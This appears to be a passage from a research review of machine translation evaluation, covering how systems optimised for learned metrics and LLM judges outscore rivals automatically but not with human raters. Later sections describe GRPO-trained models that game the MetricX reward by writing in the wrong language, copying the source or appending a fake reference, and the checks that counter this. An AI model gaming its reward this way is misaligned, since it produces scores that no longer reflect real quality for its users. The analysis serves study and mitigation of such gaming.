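In translation from English to Egyptian Arabic, the four systems with the best AutoRank all received human scores below 4 out of 100. GPT-4.1 received 77.0 despite a worse AutoRank of 6.7. The *Preliminary Ranking* lists the scores of all 37 systems in this direction, so we can work out how AutoRank went so wrong. The table applies the formula above to two of these systems. MetricX scores are negative because they are penalties.

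| Metric | Shy, raw | GPT-4.1, raw | Shy, rescaled | GPT-4.1, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.534 | 0.80 | −0.14 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.265 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| MetricX-24 | −5.7 | −7.8 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| GEMBA-ESA with Command A | 76.3 | 78.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| GEMBA-ESA with GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 84.1 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Average | | | 0.62 | 0.27 |

All three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT well above GPT-4.1. Both LLM judges ranked GPT-4.1 higher, and although one of them was GPT-4.1 scoring its own translations, the other was Command A. Shy-hunyuan-MT still came out ahead overall because there were three learned metrics to two judges, and the metrics' margins were larger.

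The likely cause is the variety of Arabic the systems used. Kocmi and colleagues found that they tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task called for the Egyptian dialect. Quality estimators usually don't receive the target language as input, so they can't penalise this. The GEMBA-ESA prompt names the language, but the LLM judges using it still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT about 75 points, while people gave it 3.

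A system can make this mistake without being optimised for a metric. ONLINE-B, an anonymised public translation service, had an AutoRank of 6.5 and a human score of 1.7. This result shows that the learned metrics share a large fault, but not how much of Shy-hunyuan-MT's high score came from training on them.

Lexical metrics can fail in a similar way. AutoRank used only chrF++ for Bhojpuri and Maasai, where learned metrics are unproven. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best chrF++ score in Maasai, but human judges gave it 4.8 points and Gemini 9.8, and both systems' translations were unusable. Systems often wrote Swahili instead of Maasai. In Bhojpuri, Shy-hunyuan-MT and SalamandraTA had almost the same chrF++ scores, 28.8 and 28.2, but human scores of 1.7 and 35.7.

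### Command A with and without optimisation

WMT25 also includes something close to a before-and-after comparison. The organisers collected translations from Command A, Cohere's general-purpose LLM with 111 billion parameters. Cohere also entered CommandA-WMT, a version adapted with preference optimisation that chose its output with MBR decoding. People rated both versions in eight translation directions. The table omits Maasai, where AutoRank used chrF++ alone and both versions scored below 2. Korean scores are MQM penalties, so closer to zero is better.

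| Direction | AutoRank, original | AutoRank, adapted | Human score, original | Human score, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English–Korean | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

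AutoRank improved in all seven translation directions. People clearly preferred the adapted version in three and the original in two, and the differences in Italian and Korean were too small to distinguish from chance. The automatic improvement therefore came with better translations, or at least no detectable loss, in five of the seven directions.

The size of an automatic gain can be misleading. In Czech-to-German translation, the adapted version improved its AutoRank from 4.8 to 2.1, ahead of Gemini and GPT-4.1, yet human judges rated it slightly but significantly below the original.

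The human score fell far more in Egyptian Arabic, by 39 points, yet most of the automatic scores improved. CometKiwi-XL rose from 0.533 to 0.621, xCOMET-XL rose from 0.238 to 0.311, and the MetricX penalty fell from 8.5 to 7.0. Command A, judging two versions of itself, also preferred the adapted one, by 77.8 to 75.8. Only the GPT-4.1 judge scored the adapted version lower, at 75.4 compared with 80.0. A plausible explanation is that the adaptation moved the model from the dialect towards standard Arabic, which the learned metrics could not detect as a mistake.

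The comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The organisers gave the original model a generic prompt and took its single most probable output, whereas Cohere used synthetic training data and a reasoning step as well as MBR decoding. Any of these could have helped or harmed the translations. Cohere's own employees also rated the Italian output.

A second comparison of this kind is between Google's Gemma 3 27B and GemTrans, a system built from it with SFT and reinforcement learning. People rated both models in five translation directions, and GemTrans had the better AutoRank in all of them. Its human score was clearly higher from Czech to Ukrainian (90.2 against 88.6) and from English to Estonian (51.7 against 45.9). In the other three directions, the human ratings showed no clear difference. From English to Czech, GemTrans improved the AutoRank from 9.2 to 5.1, but its human score was 73.2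 against 75.6 for the original Gemma.

### How far to trust the comparison

People disagree about translations, so some of the gap between the two rankings could be noise in the human scores. In WMT25, the correlation between annotators on texts they all rated ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. It was only 0.28 for Japanese, where Shy-hunyuan-MT fell furthest among the major languages. English to Czech and Czech to German each had only one annotator, so there were no other ratings to balance that person's preferences.

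In *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), ten annotators who had majored in English each scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. On average, their scores for one translation had a standard deviation of 15.6 points. Individual scores are therefore very noisy, but a WMT25 system's average covers roughly 400 scores. If the noise were similar there and independent between ratings, the standard error would be 15.6 / √400, or about 0.8 points, for one system's average and about 1.1 points for the difference between two systems.

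By that estimate, Shy-hunyuan-MT's deficit of 1.6 points to Gemini in Czech is weak evidence. Its deficits of 5.9 points in Japanese and 14.4 in Icelandic are too large to be noise. The Icelandic result is especially solid because the scores of the five annotators, paid translators with at least three years of experience, had a correlation of 0.69.

The human ratings also have problems beyond random noise. A researcher who re-examined the English to Serbian ratings found that annotators had missed invented words and marked correct passages as errors. Some had penalised translations merely for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, giving them scores anywhere from 10 to 90. The researcher therefore re-annotated 40 documents for eight systems and the human translation. In the new English to Serbian ratings, Claude and ONLINE-B did noticeably worse than in the official ones, but Gemini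 stayed ahead and Shy-hunyuan-MT kept its place just behind it, about level with GPT-4.1 and the human translation.

WMT25 also used the metrics under unfavourable conditions. Researchers normally validate them on single sentences, but WMT25 applied them to passages of about 100 words without wider context. Human annotators saw the surrounding document, and for speech they watched the original video, whereas the metrics received an automatic transcript containing errors. A system that had not gamed the metrics could therefore still lose its lead in the human evaluation, because people noticed inconsistencies between paragraphs or mistakes copied from a transcript.

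To test metrics on these passages, Wu and colleagues took the translations of each WMT25 source text by eight randomly chosen systems and compared each metric's ranking of them with the human scores. The best learned metric, a large version of CometKiwi, reached a Kendall's tau (times 100) of 5.2 from English to Chinese and 8.6 from English to Russian. A tau of 5.2 means the metric ordered roughly 53 of every 100 pairs correctly, while guessing would get 50 right.

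Noise in the human scores can't explain the learned metrics' poor result, because Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparing the translations two at a time, reached 23.1 and 30.8 against the same scores. The annotators' preferences were evidently consistent in some way that the learned metrics missed. But the result covers systems of every kind, so optimised systems may not be the main cause.

Two features of WMT25's design could also have widened the gap between the rankings. AutoRank used the whole test set, but people rated only the half on which the systems' translations differed most. Ranking by a noisy score also favours lucky systems, so the first-placed system should fall a little when people rate it, even if its developers never used a metric. But luck would have favoured different systems in different translation directions. AutoRank placed the same system first in 30 of 31, which suggests that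 the metrics consistently favoured it more than human raters did.

### The years before and after

The previous year's competition had a similar outcome. Tower-v2, a 70-billion-parameter system from the translation company Unbabel, used MBR decoding with COMET and led the automatic ranking in every direction. It did not win every direction with human judges (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Two teams with different models and methods have therefore led every direction on automatic metrics but not in human evaluation.

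WMT (2026) announced that it would not publish a preliminary automatic ranking for 2026. It also planned to have people rate all submitted systems, except obviously broken ones, instead of using metrics to choose which ones people would rate. Under this plan, a metric error could no longer keep a good system out of the human evaluation.

The human ratings from 2026 have already changed the standing of the metrics. *Hy-MT3* reproduces figures from WMT's evaluation of metrics in eight priority translation directions. The scores measure how closely a metric's comparisons between systems match those of human annotators, including how clear each difference is, and 1 is a perfect match. chrF scored 0.890, COMET-22 0.862, xCOMET-XXL 0.822 and the 2022 version of CometKiwi 0.724. The best LLM judges scored about 0.92.

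In 2022 the order was reversed, and COMET-22 and CometKiwi both agreed with expert ratings much better than chrF did. Optimisation could explain the change. Developers have spent several years training and selecting systems with COMET and related metrics, so differences in those scores may now mainly reflect how hard each system was optimised for them. Few developers optimise for chrF, which would explain why it has become more useful.

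Between 2022 and 2026, LLMs also replaced most of the older translation models, and the test texts grew longer and harder. The machine-made references of 2026 could also help chrF if the best systems use wording similar to that of the machine that wrote the references, although the single-segment tests by Vamvas and colleagues suggest the opposite. The published figures pool all the systems, so they don't show whether the learned metrics overrated the optimised systems in particular.

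Tencent no longer evaluates its translation models with xCOMET. *Hy-MT3* states that such metrics distinguish poorly between strong models, and Tencent now scores general translation with LLM judges instead. The main judge gave its largest model 85.6 on the WMT26 texts, up from 73.0 for the model's predecessor. Tencent wants this kind of evaluation to guide development as well as measure progress, which could lead to metric interference again. Its human evaluations of the new models cover game and image translation, so only automatic scores support the reported gain on general text.

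## Is a second metric independent evidence?

Optimising a system for COMET is likely to inflate its COMET score, so the usual advice is to evaluate it with a different metric. That works only if the two metrics make different errors, and learned metrics may make many of the same ones. Two studies tested the advice by optimising for each of several metrics separately and scoring every result with all of them.

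### The same candidates, several metrics

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms of metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. Interference is direct when developers use a metric to choose among finished outputs, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when they use it to change the model through its training data or objective. The researchers expected direct interference to distort evaluation more.

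To test for direct interference, the four researchers used a 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2 from Unbabel, where they all worked. They sampled 20 candidates for each sentence of the WMT 2023 test set and applied MBR decoding with four metrics in turn. The table gives the English-to-Chinese results. Lower MetricX scores are better.

| How the output was chosen | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX |
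|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| MBR with BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 1.43 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

MBR decoding with COMET raised COMET by 1.2 points and lowered chrF by 3.5. MBR decoding with chrF chose from the same 20 candidates and scored slightly above greedy decoding on chrF, so the drop came from selecting by COMET, not from sampling.

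A developer who checked the COMET-selected output would have seen an improvement with CometKiwi or MetricX but a slight decline with BLEURT. In the other three directions (English to German, German to English and Chinese to English), COMET and BLEURT each rose when the other was used to select the output, while chrF fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points. The larger Tower-v2 model lost about as much chrF in Chinese as the small one. Raising the number of candidates from 20 to 50 increased COMET by another 0.3 points without lowering chrF further.

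Pombal and colleagues then looked at individual segments. When they compared greedy output from the small and large models, as an example of ordinary improvement, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of segments. When they compared the small model with and without COMET-based MBR decoding, the figure was about 63%. On roughly a third of segments, COMET rose while chrF fell, and these segments account for the disagreement between the averages. But the two metrics disagree on many segments even when nobody has optimised for either.

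When MBR decoding left chrF unchanged, COMET rose by almost two points on average. In a normal comparison, a gain that large would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time, but the researchers warn against interpreting the gain this way after optimisation. MBR decoding with BLEURT distorted the relationship between COMET and chrF in the same way, but less strongly.

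This pattern alone doesn't prove that COMET was wrong, because better wording can raise COMET without raising chrF. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with human scores from WMT 2024, again for English to Chinese. They compared both the large Tower-v2 model, which used MBR decoding with COMET, and GPT-4, which did not, with the same four other systems. COMET was again distorted in Tower's favour, this time relative to the human scores. This result supports the gaming interpretation, but Tower and GPT-4 differ in much more than MBR decoding. Human ratings of Tower's greedy output would have been a better control, but WMT's organisers never had that output.

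### Filtering the training data

To study indirect interference, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small general-purpose model, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. They chose the pairs either at random or by taking the highest-scoring ones according to one of three quality estimators. These are the English-to-Chinese results, with the QE versions of xCOMET and MetricX.

| Training pairs | chrF | COMET | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
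|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.36 | 76.78 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| Best by CometKiwi | 26.57 | 79.28 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| Best by xCOMET | 26.13 | 77.51 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| Best by MetricX | 24.04 | 78.74 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Each of the three estimators gave its best score to the model trained on the data it had selected, so these scores can't be used to tell which filter is best. However, filtering mostly beat random selection on these scores. CometKiwi filtering improved every score, including chrF, in all four directions. Selecting training data with a learned metric can therefore raise lexical overlap, even though selecting outputs with one lowered it. This is probably because random web data contain many bad pairs, and a model trained on fewer of them makes fewer obvious errors.

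xCOMET filtering failed badly from English to German. The model's xCOMET score rose from 61.2 to 63.0, but chrF fell from 50.8 to 39.6, COMET from 69.3 to 65.5 and CometKiwi from 65.8 to 59.2. Here a second learned metric did expose the problem, even though COMET and CometKiwi come from the same family as xCOMET. A fall in a related metric is more informative than a rise, because shared errors can explain why both scores go up but not why one of them drops.

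### When people rated the selected outputs

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, ran a broader test and had people rate some of the results. They sampled 128 translations of each source text from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro in 14 translation directions. Then they selected outputs with many metrics, using reranking for quality estimators and MBR decoding for the rest. The table shows average scores for some of these selections.

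| Selected with | MetricX | xCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 76.7 | 51.7 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 |
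| BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 78.6 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 53.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

Every metric favoured the outputs selected with it, and related metrics tended to favour each other's selections. For instance, xCOMET-XXL's second-highest score in the table was for the outputs selected with CometKiwi-XXL. The choice of second metric could also change whether selection appeared to help or hurt. When MetricX was used for selection, xCOMET-XXL rose by 3.2 points, which looks like a clear improvement, but COMET-22 and BLEURT both fell slightly.

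Annotators then marked errors under MQM in translations of 400 source segments in each of six directions: English to German, Hausa, Hindi, Malayalam and Swahili, and Chinese to English. Selecting translations with a single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding. The annotators rated two sets of translations as significantly worse than greedy output: Chinese to English with MetricX-based MBR, and English to Malayalam reranked with the QE version of MetricX. Other learned metrics, such as xCOMET-XXL, had scored both as significant improvements, so a developer who checked with one of those metrics would have wrongly concluded that quality had improved.

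This contradicts the earlier experiment, in which annotators preferred MBR output selected with BLEURT. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the base models have changed. Annotators rated Gemini's greedy output above the human references in all six translation directions, so there was little clumsy wording left to fix. Selection often improved fluency further but made the translations less accurate. On Chinese user reviews, selecting with MetricX lowered the fluency penalty from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy penalty from 1.23 to 2.36.

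In one example, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and xCOMET-XXL both selected a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. Both also scored this translation above the greedy one with the human reference as input. CometKiwi-XXL and COMET-22 scored it lower, so two of the four metrics shared the error.

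### Selecting with many metrics at once

If metrics have partly different faults, combining them should help. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric, averaged the ranks and kept the candidate with the best average. Of the many combinations they tried, the most successful used all the metrics whose licences permit commercial use, including learned metrics such as MetricX, COMET-22 and BLEURT and the lexical metrics BLEU and chrF.

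Human annotators rated this ensemble's output significantly better than greedy decoding's overall, and best of all the systems in every direction except English to Hindi. Its average chrF stayed within about a point of greedy decoding's, whereas MetricX alone had lowered chrF by 6.9 points. In the example about the order, the ensemble picked a slightly clumsy but accurate translation. Only one person rated each translation, which weakens this evidence.

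Ensembles of metrics improve output selection, but they make automatic evaluation harder. A developer who uses every good metric to choose the output has no unused one left to evaluate it. Kovacs and colleagues consider the automatic evaluation of such systems an open problem.

### Can chrF settle the disagreement?

chrF might serve as an independent check, since few developers optimise for it. Pombal and colleagues tested this on WMT's 2024 competition, where the metrics had overrated Tower-v2. They measured how well each metric's comparisons between Tower-v2 and the other systems matched the human comparisons.

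Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), takes into account how clear each difference is. For two systems A and B, let p(human) be a p-value from the human ratings that is close to 0 if they clearly favour A, close to 1 if they clearly favour B, and about 0.5 if they are level. Let p(metric) be the same quantity from the metric's scores. Then:

SPA = the average over all pairs of 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

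Suppose the metric rates A clearly above B, with a p-value of 0.01. If the human p-value is 0.03, the pair scores 0.98. If people see no difference (p = 0.50), the pair scores only 0.51, because the metric shows a clear difference where people see none. If people clearly favour B (p = 0.97), the pair scores 0.04.

Across 11 translation directions, chrF had a soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) of 0.596 on system pairs that included Tower. COMET, the metric Tower was optimised for, scored 0.828, and the other learned metrics scored about 0.82. When Tower was compared only with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, SPA fell to 0.456 for chrF and 0.678 for COMET. On this evidence, chrF evaluates an optimised system less accurately than the target metric does.

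The results for individual directions suggest a less impressive reason for COMET's lead. In the comparisons with the three strong rivals, xCOMET and CometKiwi had identical SPA scores to four decimal places in all 11 directions, and COMET matched them in nine. The simplest explanation is that these metrics favored Tower with near certainty in nearly every comparison. If so, their agreement with people depended only on how good Tower really was in each language.

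chrF seems to have done the opposite in at least six directions:

| Direction | COMET | chrF | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 0.996 | 0.019 | 1.015 |
| English–Russian | 0.985 | 0.036 | 1.020 |
| English–Ukrainian | 0.732 | 0.272 | 1.004 |
| English–Spanish | 0.584 | 0.416 | 1.000 |
| English–Japanese | 0.301 | 0.699 | 1.001 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 0.218 | 0.788 | 1.007 |

A COMET p-value of 0 means that Tower certainly wins on that metric, and the pair then scores 1 − p(human). A chrF p-value of 1 means that Tower certainly loses, and the pair scores p(human). These two scores add up to 1 for any value of p(human), and the sums in the table are all very close to 1. Apparently, COMET scored Tower higher and chrF scored its rivals higher regardless of the quality of the translations, so chrF was right in Japanese and badly wrong in Czech.

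A metric that always ranks the optimised system below its rivals can't show whether that system is actually worse. chrF did better from English to Icelandic, where it scored 0.999 and COMET scored 0.502, but that direction had only two strong rivals, so the result could be due to chance.

### Correcting the inflated score

Pombal and colleagues proposed a method called MintAdjust, which estimates what a system's COMET score would have been if nobody had optimised for COMET. It needs no human ratings and works in four steps:

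1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET to choose its output. In the main experiment, this was Tower-v2 with greedy decoding.
2. Score each translation with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
3. For each translation direction, train a model to predict the COMET score from the other four scores. The researchers used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, in this case 1,000.
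4. Score the translations of every system in the comparison with the same four metrics, and replace each COMET score with the model's prediction.

If a translation has a high COMET score but its scores on the other four metrics are ordinary, the prediction will be lower than the original score. The correction can only be partial, because optimising for COMET also inflates the learned metrics among the four. The researchers hoped that these distortions would be smaller and partly cancel out.

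MintAdjust barely improved on plain COMET. Over all pairs involving Tower, SPA rose from 0.8277 to 0.8278, and against the three strong rivals it rose from 0.678 to 0.685. MintAdjust did best of the methods tested in five of the 11 directions, but for English to Ukrainian it lowered SPA from 0.814 to 0.715. It beat a similar ensemble trained on human ratings from the previous year, which reached 0.808 over all pairs.

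Changing the inputs helped more. With only reference-based metrics as inputs, MintAdjust reached 0.851, and 0.866 when it also learned from the translations of all the other systems. But rescaling and averaging these metrics on each segment, with no correction, reached 0.846. Most of the improvement therefore came from dropping the quality estimators. The researchers found these combinations by trying several on the same test data, so the best figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

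Pombal and colleagues discuss reserving some metrics for evaluation and banning developers from optimising for them. They doubt that a ban would be enough, because optimising for a permitted metric can inflate a reserved one. Reserved metrics would need to make different errors from the permitted ones, and testing this requires scarce human ratings of optimised systems.

### LLM judges as the second metric

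LLM judges are a more promising second metric because they don't need to be trained on WMT ratings, although some are. But Pombal and colleagues found that optimising for a judge causes the same problem. They used two judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, to select Chinese-to-English translations by MBR decoding. Selecting with Prometheus raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. Selecting with InstructScore produced the same pattern. Each judge also scored the other's selections above greedy output, so two judges' scores can both rise while COMET and chrF fall.

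These were small, early judges, and newer ones agree with people much better. In 2025, Lavie found that older reference-based metrics did better than LLMs on single segments, but by 2026 the best LLM judges were ahead there too. WMT's segment-level measure for 2026 compares the differences between a metric's scores for translations with the differences between human scores. According to the figures in *Hy-MT3*, the correlation was about 0.74 for the best judges, 0.61 for COMET-22, 0.60 for chrF and 0.43 for CometKiwi. Part of the change may come from the machine-made references used in 2026.

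The choice of LLM matters more than the prompt. TransRubric, Tencent's judge, checks a translation against a detailed list of possible faults. Using Gemini 3.6 Flash, it averaged 0.832 over WMT's two measures, while a competing entry with the same model scored 0.830. A judge based on the older Llama 3.3 70B averaged only 0.697, below chrF's 0.746.

chrF's high SPA in 2026, 0.890, covers comparisons between systems of every kind, whereas the 0.596 from 2024 covers only comparisons with one heavily optimised system. chrF can therefore be a good general guide and still be a poor judge of a particular optimised system.

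Judging with an LLM has also become cheap enough for routine use. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) scored the whole WMT 2026 test with GPT-5.4, using about 68 million input and 11 million output tokens. They turned off the model's reasoning and asked only for scores, without a list of errors. While developing the prompt, they discarded any version that did no better than the CometKiwi and xCOMET baselines.

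### Are the judges themselves rewards?

Developers already optimise for LLM judges, as Wu and colleagues did when choosing their WMT submission and Tencent did when training its 2025 system. Cohere has disclosed the most about how it uses judges. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) first compares metrics on 24,000 translated segments that people had rated for Cohere in ten languages. A GPT-5.4 judge that scored fluency and accuracy separately ordered 51.0% of pairs correctly, counting ties. xCOMET ordered 44.9% correctly, only slightly more than the 43.7% for a version of BLEU.

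Cohere then used LLM judges at almost every stage of training its new translation model. Judges picked source texts that were hard enough to learn from and rejected synthetic translations that scored 70 or less out of 100. They also marked errors in the model's drafts, which another LLM corrected to produce pairs for preference optimisation. Finally, a judge supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. This reinforcement learning stage did not raise the average score, and translation into a few low-resource languages got worse. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the decline to the judge's weakness in those languages.

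GPT-5.6 Sol graded the finished model with the same prompt that Cohere had used for its judges during development. This is metric interference, even if the reward came from a different LLM, because two LLMs with the same instructions may well share preferences. Researchers don't yet know how strongly the errors of current judges are correlated.

Tencent has not published the training recipe for its 2026 models, so it's unclear whether TransRubric or a similar judge served as a reward. Its evaluation shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Tencent averaged the scores of two judges, one of which was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In reasoning mode, that model also came first among all the systems tested, two points ahead of the next. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B judged with a different prompt, DeepSeek came fourth and Claude Opus 5.5 first. DeepSeek may favour its own translations when judging,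 but the different prompt could also explain the change.

TransRubric is also far more consistent than people. Over ten runs, its scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, about a fifth of the figure for Tencent's human annotators. It also agreed with experts' preferences slightly more often than the average annotator did (59.9% against 54.7%). Consistency makes small improvements easier to measure, but optimisation can exploit a consistent error more easily than a random one.

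Cohere's results repeat the original divergence, with xCOMET in place of chrF. Its translation model scored higher than Command A+, the general-purpose model built on the same foundation, with the GPT-5.6 judge (83.6 against 76.5), but slightly lower on xCOMET (80.6 against 81.0). The two metrics were run on different test sets, and Kocmi and colleagues consider the one used for xCOMET, WMT's 2024 test, too easy. When people checked one strong system's translations into nine widely spoken languages, they found major errors in 15.8% of segments from that test and 24.0% from the 2026 test. xCOMET may therefore have had few errors to detect, so the slightly lower score is weak evidence against the judge.

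## Does reinforcement learning make the divergence worse?

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so it could amplify a metric's errors much further than reranking or MBR decoding. In earlier experiments that used COMET-QE and xCOMET as rewards, chrF mostly held steady or rose. More recent studies use GRPO, usually with larger language models, and their results vary more widely. In one, overlap with the references rose in all 13 target languages, while in another the model almost stopped translating.

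### How GRPO works

Researchers at DeepSeek introduced GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, in 2024 to train a model for mathematics. In translation, one training step works like this:

1. The model samples a group of translations of one source sentence, typically 8 or 16.
2. A metric scores each translation, and the score becomes its reward, r.
3. The software calculates each translation's advantage, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
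4. An update makes translations with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose MetricX supplies the reward for translating an English sentence into Chinese. As a reward, its score ranges from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect). In the table, the scores of the three Chinese samples are invented. The fourth sample is in Korean, and its score comes from an example in *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), where MetricX gave that score to a Korean output for such a task.

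| Sample | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Good Chinese translation | −2.60 | +0.61 |
| Clumsy Chinese translation | −3.00 | −0.40 |
| Chinese translation with an error | −3.40 | −1.41 |
| Fluent Korean translation | −2.36 | +1.21 |

The mean reward is −2.84 and the standard deviation is 0.40. The update therefore favours the Korean output twice as strongly as the good Chinese translation, although their rewards differ by only a quarter of a point on a 25-point scale.

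Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If the four rewards were ten times closer together, the advantages would be the same. When a strong model's samples are nearly equal in quality, tiny metric errors can determine which one the update reinforces, and the update is as strong as if the samples differed greatly.

Repeated sampling can also make a rare fault more common. Before training, the main model in Liu and colleagues' experiments wrote in the wrong language 7.7% of the time. If every sample carried that risk independently, 47% of groups of eight would contain at least one such output. Whenever one of these outputs scores above its group's average, training makes the model more likely to write in the wrong language, so the fault appears more often in later groups. Reranking doesn't have this feedback because it doesn't change the model.

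GRPO has two restraints. Clipping removes the incentive to change an output's probability by more than about 20% in one update. A penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point over the whole run. With p as an output's current probability and p₀ as its probability under the starting model, the penalty is:

penalty = β · (p₀/p − log(p₀/p) − 1)

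The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal. Its derivative with respect to log p is β · (1 − p₀/p), which is the strength of the pull back towards the starting model. For an output that has become more probable, this pull is always less than β, which is often 0.01 or less. The Korean output's advantage pushes the other way with a strength of 1.21, so the penalty is unlikely to stop a model from learning a fault that the metric consistently rewards.

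### Training on MetricX alone

Liu and colleagues wanted to improve translation into languages with few translations to learn from. They therefore trained on source sentences alone, using a version of MetricX-24 that needs no reference translation. Their main model was LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter language model that covers more than 100 languages. The training data had 254,000 sentences across 1,016 translation directions.

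The models' outputs exposed several faults in MetricX. One task was to translate into Chinese an English sentence saying that USA Gymnastics wants to make the sport as safe as possible for athletes. MetricX gave −2.36 to a Korean output, −2.05 to a Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes concentrating on training without worrying about safety, and −3.08 to an English paraphrase. All three penalties are smaller than the 5 points for a single major error under MQM.

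Another output scored −2.91 with what Liu and colleagues call a self-generated reference. The model wrote a Chinese translation, added the label "Chinese translation", and then repeated the translation. MetricX can accept a reference in its input, so it apparently processed the repetition as a reference that matched the translation perfectly. A 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to do this in every output, but the larger models did not.

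A second learned metric would have caught only some of these faults. xCOMET scored the translation with the invented clause at 81.1 out of 100, but the Korean output at 97.9.

Liu and colleagues then trained LLaMAX with MetricX alone and with two added checks. The table shows the results, with spBLEU and xCOMET averaged over translation from seven languages into all the others. spBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces, so it works for languages written without spaces. In the xCOMET column, any output in the wrong language gets the minimum score. The references averaged 62 tokens.

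| Reward | Wrong language | Tokens per output | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

With MetricX as the only reward, the model almost stopped translating. In some directions it repeated the source sentence, which the estimator scored as perfect. A KL penalty with β = 0.01 did not prevent this. The collapse in spBLEU correctly signalled the failure, though a simple language check would have caught it too.

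*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He et al., 2024) had already addressed this kind of over-optimisation. It used a quality estimator as the reward and added hand-written rules to penalise outputs that exploited the estimator. Liu and colleagues note that several of the faults they report match earlier observations by He's team and by Yan and colleagues, whose BLEURT-trained model wrote hotel reviews.

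### Checks for language and coverage

The first added check uses language-identification software. Any output in the wrong language gets −25, the worst possible score, regardless of how MetricX rates it.

The second check pairs words in the source with words of similar meaning in the output, using embeddings. Precision, P, is the share of output words that have a partner in the source, and recall, R, is the share of source words that have a partner in the output. For an output in the right language, the full reward is:

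reward = MetricX score + 20 · 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a translation covers all 20 words of the source with 20 words, then adds 10 invented ones. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.67, so the second term is 16 instead of 20. This 4-point drop is far larger than the differences between MetricX's scores for the faulty gymnastics translations, which were all within about one point of each other.

With the language check alone, the metrics diverged in the familiar way, with xCOMET rising by 5.1 points and spBLEU falling by 3.4. Adding word alignment then raised spBLEU by 5.7 points and lowered xCOMET by only 0.6, so most of the lost lexical overlap could be avoided without giving up the xCOMET gain.

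Liu and colleagues attribute the lost overlap to over-translation, meaning that the model added content. The average lengths only partly support this explanation. The model trained with only the language check produced outputs that were too long, averaging 79 tokens, but the untrained model's outputs were even longer and still had a higher spBLEU. A few extremely long outputs may have inflated the untrained model's average. The human evaluation didn't include the model trained with only the language check, so we don't know how many of its extra words readers would have minded.

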